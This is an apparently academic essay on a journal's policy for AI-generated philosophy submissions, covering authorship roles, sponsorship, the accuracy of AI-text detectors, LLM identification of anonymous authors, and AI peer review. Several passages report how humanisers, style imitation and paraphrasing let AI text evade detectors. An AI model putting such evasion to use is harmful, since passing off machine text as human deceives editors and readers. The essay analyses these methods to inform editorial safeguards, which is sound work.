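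A pseudonymous human author can still do much of what responsibility requires. She can answer the editors' questions, and she can correct mistakes and reply to critics under the same pseudonym. The chance to claim the article later also gives her a reason to be careful. Dang and Habgood-Coote point out that a pseudonym can gain a reputation if its owner keeps using it, as Nicolas Bourbaki, the pseudonym of a group of mathematicians, has done.

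A pseudonymous corresponding agent can offer much less. She does not know how the argument came about and has declared that she deserves no credit for it, so she gains little by getting it right. If she stops answering emails, the editors have no author and no one who ever claimed to understand the article. A pseudonymous prompter is closer to the case Dang and Habgood-Coote feared. She can reveal that the idea was hers if the kidney article wins praise, or stay silent if readers discover the false citation.

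The journal follows COPE's grounds for retraction, which could make it hard to avoid retracting such an article. According to Retraction Watch, these grounds now include cases where a journal cannot verify the authorship or has "serious concerns about accountability for the research". Read strictly, the first condition would put every pseudonymous article in the journal at risk of retraction. The editors could reply that they know how to reach a human author and that she answers their questions, but they could hardly say this of an LLM's article when its agent has disappeared.

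The editors could allow a pseudonym in print but require the contributor of an AI-generated article to give them her real name in confidence. An agent has less of the usual reason for secrecy because she is not defending a view of her own, though angry readers might not care about the difference. A prompter whose idea it was has as much reason for secrecy as any author. She would have to trust the editors to keep her name secret, which authors who write their own articles for the journal need not do. She might be tempted to say she had written the article herself, and the editors would have to rely on whatever means they have of checking her declaration.

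### Assistants, schmauthors and sponsors

Kyle van Oosterum, a philosopher at Southampton, has proposed the principle that whatever is acceptable to ask of a person is, other things equal, acceptable to ask of an LLM. Weinberg (2026) restates this principle in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, saying that having an LLM perform a writing task is permissible if and only if having a person perform it would be. A writer may therefore have an LLM suggest cuts, raise objections or do a final fact check, but may not take credit for an article the LLM wrote, just as a writer may not take credit for another person's work. Van Oosterum adds that the author remains responsible for the final result.

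This fits Singer's view of disclosure well. A person may openly send a journal somebody else's article with the writer's permission, so the principle seems to allow a corresponding agent to do the same for an LLM. But the comparison fails where we trust an assistant because she is answerable too. A human fact checker can lose her job for inventing a source, which is partly why we rely on her. An LLM faces no such penalty, so a careful writer may have to check its work where she could reasonably have trusted a person. The principle also concerns what writers may do, and is little help to editors deciding whom to hold responsible when there is no author.

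Philosophers add "schm" to a word to name a substitute that serves some of the same purposes, so Earp's "schmauthorship" is a substitute for authorship. According to Schuklenk, Earp and his colleagues argue that generative AI will force journals to break up authorship into separate functions, and that different outputs may need different criteria. An author normally supplies the ideas, writes the text, receives the credit and takes the blame. Once an LLM does the writing, a journal could assign these functions separately instead of looking for one person who performs them all.

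Singer's roles already partly disaggregate authorship, since they separate the person who had the idea from the person who sent the email, but they don't assign responsibility for the article. A journal that took disaggregation seriously would also ask on its submission form who guarantees the article. Elena could then be both prompter and guarantor, or she could be the prompter and a colleague the guarantor, and Okafor would know whom to write to. But the notice beside each article would be more complicated, and hiring committees would have to learn how much weight to give the new terms.

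The sponsorship model of Eva and colleagues assigns blame more simply, by requiring at least one human sponsor for every AI-generated submission. In their example, two logicians, Laura and Bill, prompt an AI system to survey a large literature in an original way. They review the manuscript and check its citations as thoroughly as they would their own, then submit it openly as AI work and vouch for its quality. The journal might credit it to "Bard via Laura and Bill" (Bard was Google's AI chatbot at the time). This would breach COPE's rule if the journal treated Bard as an author, but Eva and colleagues are open to other conventions, and their model works equally well with only the sponsors' names.

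Of these proposals, sponsorship would help Okafor most. Laura and Bill have said that they checked the citations, so they can't reply that they only wrote a prompt. Unlike people who add a paragraph to qualify as authors, sponsors don't have to pretend that the ideas were theirs. Singer could adopt sponsorship by keeping his roles to describe who did what and requiring every contributor, including a corresponding agent, to act as sponsor or find one. He would lose only the articles that nobody competent was willing to vouch for, and losing those might help a journal that is short of reviewers.

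Some of the limits that Eva and colleagues would place on AI-generated submissions depend on knowing who the sponsors are. A philosopher might be allowed to sponsor only one such article a year, or have to wait a year before submitting her own work to the same journal, or each article might need three sponsors. If a journal has only an email address for some contributors, one person could open three accounts and sponsor the same article three times. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* could cap the total number of such articles it reviews in a year without knowing anyone's name, but it would have to identify sponsors to enforce limits on each one.

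## Detecting AI-written text and checking a declaration

Editors who know a contributor only by an email address have little except the submitted text to check her declared role against. Singer wants them to run the text through an AI detector, currently Pangram, and compare its estimate with the declaration. This works only if the detector makes few mistakes on academic writing and its estimate is relevant to the role the contributor declared.

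### How a detector reaches a verdict

Pangram is a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Its developers train it on texts they know to be human-written or AI-generated, adjusting it until the AI-generated ones score higher. Its founder has called it a black box because nobody can trace how it reaches its verdicts, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. An editor who writes to a contributor about a high score therefore can't tell her which features of her prose produced it.

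MELD, an open-source detector, is easier to inspect. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, explains that its training produces a set of reference points for human writing and another for various families of AI models. MELD scores how closely each token of a new text resembles each set, then uses these results to score the whole text. According to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), Pangram splits any text over 400 words into smaller windows, assesses each one and combines the results. This lets it find a single AI-written section in an otherwise human-written article.

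A score becomes a verdict only when somebody chooses a threshold and flags every text that reaches it. If *s* is the score and *t* the threshold, the two error rates are:

- false positive rate = Pr(*s* ≥ *t*, given that a person wrote the text)
- false negative rate = Pr(*s* < *t*, given that an LLM wrote the text)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detection threshold of 0.5 flags 98 of 100 AI-generated articles and 3 of 100 human-written ones. Raising it to 0.9 might clear the three human-written articles but miss seven AI-generated ones instead of two. A journal should prefer the higher threshold if it rejects flagged papers without further inquiry, but it can use the lower one if it only asks the contributor for an explanation.

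### The test that Singer relies on

Singer's confidence in Pangram comes from a study by two Chicago economists, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025). They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. They had four LLMs (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length but different wording. They ran everything through three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) and an older open-source detector based on the RoBERTa model.

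Pangram made the fewest errors overall. Its results by type of passage were:

| Passages | Average length of the human texts | False positive rate | Highest false negative rate for any of the four LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 967 words | 0% | 0% |
| Résumés | 790 words | 0% | 0% |
| News articles | 460 words | 0.08% | 0.33% |
| Blog posts | 199 words | 0% | 1% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 words | 0.75% | 2% |
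| Amazon reviews | 80 words | 0.5% | 0.5% |

GPTZero and OriginalityAI also did well on the longer passages but missed up to 7 per cent and 5 per cent, respectively, of some models' short reviews. The RoBERTa detector was useless because it flagged between 31 and 78 per cent of the human passages as AI-written, depending on the genre.

These figures show each detector at its best, because Jabarian and Imas looked at the scores for each genre and then chose the threshold that maximised the difference between the share of AI passages caught and the share of human passages wrongly flagged. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. To find the best threshold for philosophy articles, an editor would have to test a large set of articles already known to be human or AI-written. With a threshold of 0.5 for every genre, Pangram still flagged no human passages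 but missed between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent of the AI-generated ones, depending on the LLM. Most of the misses were probably short passages, since its scores separated human from AI text almost perfectly for novels.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide how many false positives it will tolerate and then set the detector's threshold to match. When they capped the false positive rate at 0.01 per cent, which in a sample of this size means no false positives, Pangram missed only about 1 per cent of the passages written by most models.

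They also put the AI-generated passages through StealthGPT, a humaniser meant to rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages. OriginalityAI missed about 5 per cent of the longer passages and up to 21 per cent of the shorter ones, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres.

Singer reports the study accurately and admits, in the essay that Your Democracy reprinted, that "none of the passages tested was an academic article". He finds it hard to see why the results wouldn't carry over, but thinks this would be worth checking. One reason for doubt is that most of the long passages came from novels published before 2000, some of them so old-fashioned that they had no full stops. Such a passage is probably fairly easy to tell from Claude's version. A philosophy article written in 2026 may be harder to tell from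 an LLM's imitation, because both are likely to announce a thesis, number their premises and hedge their conclusions.

### Academic prose and newer models

Epoch AI, an AI research institute, ran a test closer to what Singer needs, with detectors as they stood in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, a third of them from scientific papers, and three newer LLMs: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages and caught all 297 passages that the LLMs wrote from a simple prompt. But when Epoch AI asked the LLMs to imitate a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10 per cent of the imitations overall and 25 per cent of the scientific ones. It missed 48 per cent of Gemini's scientific imitations, though that was only 16 of 33 passages.

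Some of these misses were partial, because Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting those verdicts as detections would reduce Pangram's overall miss rate from 10 to 6 per cent. A philosophy article is also perhaps twenty times as long as these passages, which gives a detector much more text to analyse. But Pangram missed only 1 per cent of the imitated fiction, so its record on novels is a poor guide to its performance on academic prose. Singer's assumption holds for AI text unless somebody has taken trouble to disguise it.

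The absence of false positives is encouraging but doesn't prove much by itself, because a detector that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of scientific passages would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no errors on Epoch AI's 165. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that in a larger sample, Pangram 4, a later version, flagged only 2 of 20,100 control web pages from before AI text was common. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ran Pangram 4.1 on collections that included peer reviews, student essays and academic writing. It flagged none of 9,687 English texts by people and caught 97 per cent of the fully AI-generated ones. One of the twelve authors works for Pangram, but several general-purpose LLMs that they tested did about as well, so the result does not seem biased in the company's favour.

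*Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* also provides some evidence, having used Pangram on full-length research articles from 13 major journals. Pangram found almost no AI text in papers from 2021 to 2024, but it classified at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4 per cent of the 2025 papers. Since hardly anyone could have used an LLM for a paper published in 2021, Pangram evidently doesn't mistake stiff biomedical prose for AI writing. Philosophers write differently, but their prose probably wouldn't cause many more false alarms.

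### How many flags are right

Even with a low error rate, a high proportion of accusations can be wrong if few submissions are AI-written. For illustration, an imaginary journal might receive 200 submissions a year and use a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent and a false negative rate of 5 per cent.

| AI-written papers among 200 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
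|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 1.6 | 96% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 1.96 | 66% |

If LLMs wrote 40 of 200 papers, a detector that flags 95 per cent of LLM-written papers and 1 per cent of human-written ones will flag, on average, 38 of the 40 and 1.6 of the other 160. If LLMs wrote only 4 of the 200, it will flag on average 3.8 of them and nearly 2 of the other 196. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second about a third of the papers it flags were written by humans.

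Singer's scheme could push a journal towards the second case. Suppose that 36 of the 40 contributors with AI-written papers declare them. The editors then need the detector only for the other 164 papers, whose contributors all say that a person wrote them. On average, it flags 3.8 of the four false declarations and 1.6 of the 160 true ones, so about 30 per cent of its flags are wrong, and editors should trust a flag less as more contributors declare their AI-written papers.

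A much lower false positive rate removes most of this problem. Pangram's developers report a rate of one in 10,000, according to Noichl. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag one of the 160 human papers about once every 60 years, and more than 99 per cent of its accusations would be right. The large tests of Pangram are roughly consistent with the company's figure for texts that people wrote unaided. If that figure holds for philosophy, missed AI-written papers are a bigger risk for Singer's editors than false accusations. If Pangram missed 25 per cent of AI-written papers, as it did with the scientific imitations in Epoch AI's test, it would miss one of the four false declarations.

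Well before these results, Knoks, Vogel and colleagues (2024), in *AI Generated Content and Academic Journals*, asked fellow philosophers whether a journal may refuse an article solely because a website put the likelihood of AI generation above, say, 90 per cent. The base-rate calculation gives a reason to hesitate, because what a flag shows depends on the proportion of the journal's submissions that are AI-written, which the website has no data on. Editors who also have a contributor's declaration and can ask questions are in a much better position than those with only a detector's score.

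### Noichl's estimate for philosophy

The proportion of AI-written work also matters in judging Noichl's finding that about 12 per cent of the philosophy published in 2026 involves some AI assistance. His sample of texts of at least 1,500 words included 196 from *Philosophers' Imprint* and 372 from *Ergo*, both respected open-access journals. Another 4,723 came from the online archive PhilSci-Archive and 29,954 from PhilPapers' PhilArchive, and many of these archive texts were unpublished. The 12 per cent figure concerns the roughly 12,000 published papers in the sample. The estimate for 2026 is less certain than those for earlier years, because his source for the PhilPapers texts had only about a third of that year's records.

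Noichl used MELD because it is open source and Pangram would have cost him around five dollars a paper. He calibrated it on papers from 2021 and 2022, because people wrote nearly all of them before ChatGPT appeared. For each source, he chose the threshold at which MELD wrongly flagged 1 per cent of these early papers, then applied it to later ones.

The result depends on how well that calibration carries over, though AI use in philosophy would not be rare under any of the following assumptions. If the false positive rate is still 1 per cent and MELD detects 99.7 per cent of AI text, as it did on its developers' own test data, a flagged share of 12 per cent implies a true share of about 11 per cent. If MELD now detects only 80 per cent, because it is weaker on the newest LLMs, the true share is nearer 14 per cent. If philosophers have started to write more like chatbots, and MELD now wrongly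 flags 3 per cent of human work, the true share is only about 9 per cent.

Studies of other fields suggest the figure is plausible. *How often is AI being used* (Leiter Reports, 2026) describes how the legal scholar Julian Nyarko ran Pangram on articles in top law reviews and found some sign of AI in 9 of 273 from 2025. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a much higher share, 29 per cent, for American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026. We can't rank the fields from these figures because the studies cover different years and kinds of writing.

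Noichl says he was not trying to judge individual authors, so he worried as much about missed AI text as about false alarms. Editors who want to check a declaration need a stricter threshold, because his would wrongly flag two papers in a batch of 200 human-written ones.

### Wording and ideas

Even if Pangram estimated the extent of AI-written text in an article perfectly, it would measure only the wording. Singer's four roles, from author to corresponding agent, depend largely on who had the ideas, and a person can put an LLM's ideas into her own words or have an LLM write up her own ideas.

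Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, tested how much difference this makes. They had LLMs write documents from outlines of varying detail, some based on human texts and some on AI-generated ones. Pangram 4 flagged 92 per cent of the documents that LLMs wrote from full human outlines, although all the main points came from a person. For the opposite case, they gave 17 computer scientists outlines of AI-generated stories and had them write 50 stories in their own words. Pangram flagged only 8 per cent of these, although an LLM had invented the plots. Combined with its results on ordinary human and AI texts, this gives four cases:

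| Source of the ideas | Source of the wording | Share that Pangram 4 flagged | Role that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 0.3% | Author |
| Person | LLM | 92% | Author, co-author with AI or prompter |
| LLM | Person | 8% | None fits well |
| LLM | LLM | 97% | Prompter or corresponding agent |

A low estimate is therefore consistent with a declaration of authorship even if an LLM supplied the whole argument, as when someone asks an LLM for an original objection to a theory of punishment and writes it up herself. A high estimate means that an LLM probably produced the text, but the editors can't tell from it whether a philosopher spent months on the argument or someone only forwarded the file. Pangram can cast doubt on little besides the claim that a person wrote the sentences.

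Detectors can also flag human writing that AI has only lightly edited. In one collection of student essays that Rajendhran and colleagues used, Pangram flagged 55 per cent of human essays after an LLM had made only minor corrections. Whether these are errors depends on what counts as AI-written, and Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that researchers have no consistent or precise definition of the text they are trying to detect. A philosopher who wrote every paragraph and then had ChatGPT correct her punctuation might truthfully declare that she is the author and still have a high AI percentage printed beside her name.

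Publishing such a number can distract readers from an article's argument. In August 2026 the economist Ricardo Hausmann published an essay on tariffs in the *Financial Times* after using AI to shorten it. Saunders (2026) recounts in *No One Has Run the AI Studies* that a political scientist then posted a Pangram scan that scored the essay above 70 per cent. The mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova had used AI to edit an article about university admissions, and a student newspaper printed her score of 33 per cent. Saunders complains that by the end of the week Stankova was defending herself and nobody was discussing her argument. Singer wants readers to judge an article by its arguments, so he has reason to print a sentence explaining the number, or to keep the number for the editors and print only the declaration.

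Software that looks for the source of ideas would suit his scheme better. Rajendhran and colleagues built such a detector, IdeaLens, which reduces a document to an outline of what each part does and claims, then classifies the outline instead of the prose. They trained it on about 840,000 web documents, using Pangram's verdicts as labels and assuming that whoever wrote the words had also supplied the ideas. IdeaLens attributed the ideas to AI in only 7 per cent of the AI texts based on full human outlines, and in 68 per cent of the human stories based on AI plans. It tends to attribute ideas to AI when they contain details that could apply to anything, or claims that go beyond the evidence. The strongest LLMs may already do better. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised that the ideas came from AI in 98 per cent of stories that people had written from AI plans.

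It would be rash to rely on IdeaLens for philosophy yet. Results from the plots of 50 short stories may not apply to philosophical arguments, and the sample is small. IdeaLens also has to choose between "human" and "AI", and doesn't cope well with documents whose ideas came from both, as they often will when a philosopher talks through an argument with an LLM for weeks. Even the philosopher may not know which of them thought of the crucial distinction. Careless human philosophers also give vague details and make overconfident claims. Rajendhran and colleagues warn against treating the tool's predictions alone as conclusive evidence.

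### Naming the author from the text

Desai and colleagues also tested whether leading LLMs could name the author of a single text without web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 56 per cent of 398 private peer reviews by six people, and for 55 per cent of 15,136 reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the conference reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public, so the model could not have memorised the answers and must have identified the reviewers from what it had learned about them elsewhere.

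Success depended on how familiar the LLM was with the writer. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to rate its familiarity with each conference reviewer. It had named the reviewer of 76 per cent of the reviews by those it rated most familiar, and of none by those it rated completely unfamiliar. Its confidence was also a useful guide to its accuracy. Across the public texts in the study, it was right 87 per cent of the time when it put its confidence at 25 per cent or more.

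The topic alone was seldom enough to identify an author. Claude Opus 5.5 was tested on 34 recent papers on language processing and correctly named an author for 12 per cent of them from keywords only, 53 per cent from the title and abstract, and 76 per cent from the full text. Philosophers usually write alone, so an LLM has only one correct name to find, but a single writer's style may also be easier to recognise than a mixture of several.

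In principle, editors could use this to check who wrote a submission. If an LLM confidently attributes an article to the philosopher who submitted it, that supports her claim to be its author. If it fails to name her, she may not have published enough for the LLM to recognise her, so the test would favour famous authors over graduate students. A match wouldn't prove authorship either. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users whom it knew well and could already identify from their real comments. For 45 per cent of these users, it attributed at least one imitation to the real user.

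One advantage of general-purpose LLMs over Pangram is that they give reasons for their verdicts, so an editor could show a contributor the passages that an LLM cited and ask about them. But an LLM can give a convincing explanation for a wrong verdict. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date in a text from before LLMs existed as proof that the text was human. When it did this with texts that had human ideas and AI wording, its accuracy on the wording fell from 80 to 35 per cent.

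For the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, the findings are more worrying for pseudonymous authors than they are useful to editors. The precautions the journal recommends to these authors do not disguise their prose. Anyone can paste a published article into an LLM and ask who wrote it, and Desai and colleagues found that LLMs rarely refuse. The danger also grows after publication. A doctoral student whom no LLM recognises today may publish ten papers under her own name by 2032. A later LLM could then connect them with the pseudonymous article she wrote in 2026, and she would be unable to withdraw the evidence.

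*What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg, 2026) asks what this means for peer review. A commenter replied that blind review in philosophy already relies partly on an honour system, because reviewers could usually find out who wrote a paper if they tried. That offers some reassurance about reviewers, but the journal's pseudonyms are meant to protect authors from hostile outsiders, who are not bound by that system.

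An author could have an LLM paraphrase her article to hide her style, but this gives only partial protection. In Desai and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing reduced Claude Opus 5.5's success at identifying authors from about 41 to 15 per cent on private reviews, but only from 35 to 31 per cent on research papers. A philosopher who wrote every word of an argument about group differences in intelligence, then had an LLM rewrite it for her own safety, would also probably receive a high score from the detector Pangram. Singer's scheme would print that score beside her declaration that she is the author. The score would mislead readers about her work, and if she explained it publicly, hostile readers would learn that she had something to hide. If the journal prints estimates, it should let such authors explain the rewriting to the editors in confidence.

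The editors' own checks create a smaller risk. Daily Nous advises referees not to put a suspicious manuscript into an AI detector, partly because this may breach confidentiality. Editors who send a pseudonymous article to an outside company take a similar risk. They could ask authors for permission first, or run an open-source detector on their own computer and accept somewhat lower accuracy. They should not ask an LLM to identify a pseudonymous author to check her declaration, since this would break the promise under which she submitted the article.

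### The arms race

Singer accepts that his scheme can work only while the best detector stays ahead of the best humaniser. He fears that people will rewrite AI-generated papers until they pass, or submit so many versions that one gets through, and that people with more money will have an advantage. Jabarian and Imas also expect a continuing race between detectors, LLMs and humanisers, and recommend regular public audits of the detectors so that institutions can reset their thresholds.

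It isn't clear whether detection can keep up with AI-generated text. Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders think it unlikely that any editor or technology can keep telling human writing from machine writing. In *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, published on Schneier on Security, they recall that the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions in 2023 because LLMs had written so many of them. The magazine later reopened, claiming to have an adequate way to tell human submissions from machine-written ones, but Schneier and Sanders doubt that it will keep working.

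Recent results are more favourable to detectors. Desai and colleagues compared 72 LLMs released since July 2024 and found that the more capable ones were also much better at recognising AI-written text and ideas. The abilities that make an LLM write better also seem to make it better at recognising where writing comes from, so progress need not favour people who want to deceive. But Epoch AI's results for imitated scientific prose show that detectors are already behind in some cases. An editor who started using Pangram because of a 2025 study should check how well the current version detects text from current LLMs, and any printed estimate should include the version that produced it.

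Singer's main reply is that a journal that rejects AI-generated papers also needs a detector, and a well-disguised paper will fool it just as easily. This is correct, and Singer could have added that a ban gives more people a reason to cheat. Everyone who wants to publish an AI-generated article in the journal would have to hide its origin, whereas under his scheme only those who want credit for writing it have a reason to. For example, a retired philosopher who thinks an LLM has found a serious flaw in utilitarianism, and who doesn't care about getting credit, could submit the article openly.

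Singer's scheme would probably reduce the number of people who deceive the editors, but those with the strongest motive to cheat would remain. A lecturer who needs one more publication for tenure gains little from an article that names her as its prompter, so she has as much reason to disguise it as she would under a ban. She might even gain more from succeeding, because if the journal prints "author" beside a low estimate, a hiring committee will take this as certification that she wrote the article herself, which most journals don't explicitly provide.

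His worry about multiple versions is also more serious for his own journal than for most, because it requires only an email address and can't easily tell whether 20 submissions came from 20 people. If each version had an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping detection, someone who submitted 20 would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one past the detector. In practice the versions would resemble each other, which lowers that chance and lets an attentive editor notice the pattern. Each version would also still have to satisfy the reviewers.

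If detectors eventually fail altogether, this will weaken Singer's argument for publishing good AI-generated articles less than he suggests. The editors could no longer confirm who wrote what, but they could still publish an openly declared article with a sponsor who had checked it. A ban on AI-generated articles would then depend entirely on authors' honesty. Schneier and Sanders expect that outlets that want only human work will have to limit submissions to authors they trust. The *Journal of Controversial Ideas* could hardly do that while accepting articles from people who won't reveal their identities.

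## Whether reviewers could apply the standard

Even if every contributor told the truth about how an article was produced, so that editors no longer needed a detector, the editors would still have to judge whether the article was good. Singer would have them publish it if the best available reviewers, human and AI, agree that it meets the journal's standard. How often reviewers would agree on this depends on how good the articles are and how well the reviewers judge them. The journal also has to find people to read the articles that fail.

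### How good AI-written philosophy is

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, an editor, calls himself "ideologically committed" to the idea that a worthwhile AI-generated article could exist. In the Daily Nous discussion of refereeing, he said that he had received about a dozen papers that he suspected an AI system had largely written, and that only one had seemed promising enough to send to a referee. Another reached a referee before he recognised it, and he apologised to the referee. Some of the papers carefully set up a formal apparatus but never used it, and others said they would give an argument but didn't. Easwaran often saw an interesting idea in them that he wanted somebody to write a good paper about.

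One in twelve is a rough estimate at best. Even if the dozen papers were a random sample, the true share of promising ones could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to nearly 40 per cent. But the sample was not random. Easwaran counted only papers that made him suspicious, and bad writing is one thing that makes an editor suspicious, so he may have taken a good AI-generated article for a person's work. On the other hand, a paper that deserves a referee's time often turns out not to deserve publication.

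Daniel Greco, who has seen papers that looked AI-written both as an editor and as a referee, said in the same discussion that none had yet been good enough to make him wonder what to do with it. The ones he noticed went on for pages with very little content. Max Noichl's estimate of AI use in published philosophy, in Daily Nous, suggests that reviewers approve text with some AI involvement, but it doesn't show how often they approve articles that an LLM mostly wrote.

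Cal Newport's *Easy is Overrated* reports a larger set of decisions, from an analysis of submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*, whose editors did not know how much AI each author had used. They desk-rejected nearly 70 per cent of the manuscripts that used AI heavily, compared with 44 per cent of those written without it. They eventually accepted 3.2 per cent of the papers with heavy AI use and 12 per cent of those with little. If the papers written without AI and those with little AI use are roughly the same group, the editors accepted about 11 per cent of the AI-heavy papers that got past desk rejection and about 21 per cent of the others that did. Desk rejection had therefore removed much, but not all, of the difference between the two groups.

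These figures don't prove that AI made the papers worse, since weaker researchers may rely on it more. But an editor deciding what to expect from submissions doesn't need to know the cause. AI-heavy papers do worse on average, even when editors don't know which papers are AI-heavy, and about one in 31 still succeeds.

A group of papers can be poor on average and still include some good ones. Suppose reviewers score every paper, the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the journal accepts everything above a fixed mark. An acceptance rate of 12 per cent puts the mark about 1.18 standard deviations above the average for papers with little AI, and a rate of 3.2 per cent puts it 1.85 above the average for AI-heavy papers. The two averages are only about 0.7 standard deviations apart, which for the heights of adult men would be about five centimetres. A modest difference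 in the average makes a large difference to the number of papers above a high mark. For example, if the AI-heavy average rose by 0.3 standard deviations, that group's acceptance rate would nearly double, to about 6 per cent.

Contributors can also improve their chances by generating fifty drafts and submitting the best, but only if they can tell which one is best. A contributor who makes that choice reliably has already done much of a reviewer's job.

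Strohmaier expects AI systems to drive much of philosophy, but for now he finds AI writing "often atrocious" unless somebody revises it massively. He reviewed a computer science paper that he took to be AI-written. It was full of endless sentences and put important information in its appendices while dwelling on details that hardly mattered. He also says that LLMs tend to make minor technical points, and that nobody has yet documented a clear case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem.

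Strohmaier is optimistic about AI in philosophy because philosophical questions are connected. The answer to a question in metaphysics may depend on claims about language, knowledge or physics, and few people can follow all the relevant debates. AI systems could collect those claims, translate published theories into formal logic and search for counterexamples on a scale that no person could manage. He thinks this requires only the limited inventiveness that AI has already shown in mathematics, for example in finding a new way to multiply matrices. He expects the best results in areas such as decision theory and formal epistemology, which studies belief and evidence with mathematical tools.

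Suppose a philosopher has defended five principles for dividing goods fairly, and an AI system finds a case with three people in which the principles conflict. A referee can check that case in an afternoon. Strohmaier says that the grating prose of LLMs does not matter for such work, which is true of the search. But a journal article also has to explain why the conflict is interesting and which principle to reject, and bad prose and a poor sense of proportion matter there. A person may have to supply that part, as Goldstein did when he chose the thesis and corrected the errors in the article that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published.

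### A contest for AI-written essays

A current contest may give a better idea of the best that AI can do. According to *AI Philosophy Competition*, the announcement by organisers Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, each entrant could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. An AI system had to generate most of each essay, though entrants could give it some guidance. Entrants also had to explain how they had produced each essay. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Easwaran and Greco, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. First prize is $3,000, and a separate $5,000 fund rewards creative methods.

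The contest will be more informative about the best essays than about the average one, which suits Singer's question. However, the judges know every entry is mostly AI-generated and have no human essays for comparison. An essay could also win without being good enough for a journal. A closer test of Singer's condition would mix the leading entries with recent journal submissions by people and have referees judge them as usual, without knowing which were which.

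The choice of judges may matter too. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) describes the panel as good but inclined towards fairly technical areas, where one might expect LLMs to do better. Success there would fit Strohmaier's prediction, but it would be weaker evidence about the articles Singer's journal receives, since an article on punishment or discrimination usually depends more on judging which considerations matter than on a proof.

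The reports on method could be as useful to editors as the ranking. If the winner typed one prompt, journals should expect many good articles soon. If she spent two months guiding the system, good articles will stay scarce for a while, and her role will look much more like an author's. A reader of the announcement predicted that the winning methods would mostly make up for weaknesses that AI companies will fix anyway. If so, the months of guidance would become unnecessary.

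Every entry needs a human custodian who gives a real name and email address, although the custodian need not have contributed any philosophy. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an email about this rule from an AI agent called Clips. The agent had generated an essay of about 2,300 words but, according to the email, had found nobody to act as its custodian. Weinberg wondered whether somebody was playing a joke on him. Still, when he asked follow-up questions, the agent reasonably replied that the contest can reveal only what AI does "when a human vouches". Judges never see the essays that nobody would vouch for, so the entries are probably better than what a journal would receive if it asked only for an email address.

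### Reviewers who know what they are reading

Blind review would not hide an AI origin if the editors showed reviewers the contributor's declaration. A small study suggests how this might affect them. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) summarises the study, in which Yibo Meng and three colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. The scholars assessed anonymised answers to philosophical questions, rated generative AI's philosophical abilities and gave interviews about their changing attitudes. As they became more familiar with AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence but also drew sharper boundaries around what they considered "genuinely philosophical thinking".

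They may have learned something. A teacher who has only read students' essays may treat a clear structure as a sign of philosophical ability, until a machine routinely produces clear structures and she realises that she had valued something else. Or they may have changed the standard so that AI would keep failing it. The study does not show which happened, and it concerns opinions about AI more than verdicts on articles.

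A reviewer could come to believe that an LLM cannot do real philosophy and reject an article labelled as AI-generated without finding anything wrong with it. Singer's list of faults offers some protection, because an editor can ask the reviewer which objection the article overlooks or which claim is imprecise, and give less weight to the report if the reviewer has no answer. It would be simpler to withhold the declaration of AI use from reviewers until they have submitted their reports.

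### What AI reviewers would add

AI reviewers might notice faults that human reviewers miss, which is the obvious reason to use both. Suppose each group wrongly approves 20 per cent of unsound papers. If their mistakes are independent, only 4 per cent of unsound papers will get past both. If both miss exactly the same faults, 20 per cent still will. Requiring both to approve a paper also means rejecting more sound papers. If each approves 80 per cent of sound papers, again independently, both will approve only 64 per cent.

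AI reviewers therefore help most if they are competent and make different mistakes from people. The evidence on competence is mixed. *Paper Circle* (2026) describes a test in which four LLMs scored 50 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The correlation between their scores and those of the human reviewers was generally below 0.25, where 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell together perfectly. At that level, the LLMs' scores generally accounted for at most about 6 per cent of the variation in the human scores.

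On several criteria the LLMs' scores were not far from the human scores on average, but this is weak evidence that they could judge papers. A reviewer who gave every paper six out of ten would often be close too, and would be no help in choosing between papers. The four LLMs were open models, including two versions of one designed for programming, and all were well behind the best available at the time. Human reviewers also disagree with each other, so no AI system could match all of them. The result is a warning about cheap AI review, but it can't show how the best LLMs would do.

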